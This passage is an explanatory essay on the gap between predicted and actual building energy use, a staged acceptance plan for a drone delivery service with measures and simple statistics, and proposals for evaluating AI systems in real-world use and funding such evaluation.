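*Predicted vs. actual energy performance of non-domestic buildings* (Menezes, Cripps and colleagues, 2012) describes data from CarbonBuzz, a British platform for comparing buildings' predicted and actual energy use. Schools and offices used about 60–70% more electricity than predicted, and university buildings used over 85% more.

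Part of the gap arises because calculations for building regulations leave out some plug-in equipment. Designers also make unrealistic assumptions about how people will use and manage a building, and they seldom hear how their earlier buildings performed. When Menezes and colleagues put measurements from an occupied London office into a model of its electricity use, the model's estimate came within 3% of actual consumption.

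This suggests that the wrong assumptions, rather than the calculations, caused much of the error. A checker who repeated the original calculations would have confirmed the wrong prediction. The 3% figure does not show that the improved model would predict a different building equally well, because the measurements came from the building the model described. An AI system checking a design has the same difficulty because, until people move in, it can test the assumptions only against records of other buildings.

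### Accepting the drone service in stages

The parties can limit the harm from wrong assumptions by accepting Plan D in stages:

1. **Trial flights, two weeks.** The operator flies one route by day without cargo. A safety engineer and the council's noise officer compare the measurements with the simulation.
2. **Pilot, 90 days.** The operator makes 20 deliveries a day on that route. It needs the clinic's agreement and the council's approval to continue.
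3. **Limited service, one year.** The operator flies all routes, with at most 40 flights a day. The permit then expires unless the council renews it.

Before the pilot, each party chooses a measure and agrees with the others on what result will reopen the question. The clinic and residents need their own measures because the operator could otherwise report only cost and the number of deliveries.

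| Party | Measure | Result that reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Cost per delivery, including the van | Above the agreed limit for three months |
| Clinic | Medicines that arrive on time, counted separately for windy days | Below 95% in any month |
| Residents | Disturbed nights, compared with similar streets without drones | More than one extra night a month |

Some events should reopen the question regardless of the measured results, including a crash, traffic above the limit, or the discovery of an affected group that nobody had listed. A new version of the AI model that schedules the flights should also trigger a review, because an earlier check may no longer apply. The adjustment to the Remote Labor Index's judge, for example, worked on older agents but failed on newer ones. In most cases the council can review the evidence while flights continue, since suspending them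 would interrupt the clinic's deliveries, but after a crash flights should stop before the review begins.

The parties also need a way for people to report problems that their measures miss. The council should run it, because the operator benefits when fewer complaints are recorded. An AI system could match each complaint with the flight records and group similar ones, but it should not close a complaint just because the hourly noise average met the limit, since the complaint may be evidence that the limit is wrong. The council also needs to survey randomly chosen homes, because people who expect no answer stop complaining.

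Even a successful pilot leaves some risks uncertain. Suppose that all 1,800 pilot flights end without a crash. The highest crash rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is a rate of about one crash in 600 flights. At 40 flights a day, that would mean about 24 crashes a year. The pilot program is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the safety engineer needs other evidence, such as tests of the aircraft's parts and records of the same model's flights elsewhere.

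### Effects that a pilot can miss

Some effects appear only after the pilot has ended. If the strong winds come in winter, a summer pilot may never use the van. Effects on residents' tolerance of the noise and on local shops would also take longer than 90 days to appear.

The parties also cannot observe what would have happened without the drones. Suppose that homes under the route had 3.0 disturbed nights a month before the pilot and 4.8 during it. The increase of 1.8 appears to break the residents' limit. But on similar streets without drones, disturbed nights rose from 3.0 to 4.1, perhaps because people opened their windows in the heat. The estimated effect of the drones is the difference between the two increases:

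(4.8 − 3.0) − (4.1 − 3.0) = 0.7 nights a month

This meets the limit, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without drones. If the comparison streets had roadworks that summer, the estimate is too low. The operator could get better evidence by randomly choosing which nights to fly and comparing sleep on nights with and without flights. That would not work for the local shops, because their owners respond to the service as a whole, and we can't observe the same city without it over the same period.

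The service can also change what people need. Once the clinic trusts the drones, it may keep fewer medicines in stock. A late delivery that used to be an inconvenience could then mean a missed dose, so 95% on-time delivery may no longer be enough. The residents who mind the noise most may move away, and the survey results would then improve even though the service had driven people from their homes. To detect this, the council should keep in touch with the households that lived there at the start.

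Success can also increase the number of flights. If cheap delivery raises traffic from three passes an hour to six, the service exceeds the 45 dB limit even though each aircraft is as quiet as before. The permit should therefore state how many flights the parties have accepted.

An AI system can watch for many of these changes, such as the clinic's orders becoming smaller and more frequent. But the clinic has to explain what a late delivery now means for its patients, and the parties have to agree on any new standard.

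### Evaluating AI in use, and who pays for it

Recent proposals would apply similar methods to AI systems themselves. Tabassi and colleagues, summarising a workshop of more than 40 experts, recommend testing agents in realistic conditions and monitoring them after release, because their behaviour can change as their users and surroundings change.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes an infrastructure called FRAME, still under development. Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what happened, including when they corrected an answer, worked around a problem or gave up. Scripted conversations would run through the same tasks without people. Human evaluators and an AI judge would classify the results, which would show where automatic tests produce different results from actual use. FRAME would publish regular indicators,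 such as how much rework a system causes and which groups have to do extra work to get the same result.

This would measure outcomes that ordinary benchmarks miss. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI gave employees more tasks to juggle and made their work more fragmented instead of freeing up their time. But FRAME's panels would perform substitute tasks in a test environment, partly to protect participants from harm, so the results would not reflect everything that happens in a real workplace. The panels would also consist of people who use the AI system, so test designers would have to deliberately include the residents under the drone routes, who never use it.

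These methods are expensive. Scale Labs says human evaluation makes it hard to test new agents often. Its reliability figure is based on three evaluators per project, and scoring the 230 private projects that way takes 690 verdicts for each agent. Schwartz and Waters want organisations to share one infrastructure, paid for by sponsors, instead of each building its own. Sharing would cut costs, but sponsors would also help design the test scenarios and may overlook people outside their organisations. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants would be enough to support independent evaluators and want research into other ways of paying them.

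For a single project, the cost can be modest. If the council surveys 100 homes under the routes and 100 on comparison streets every month, at $10 a home, it spends $24,000 a year, or about $1.64 a flight over 14,600 flights. The council could charge the operator for this as a condition of the permit and run the survey itself, so that the operator does not control the evidence.
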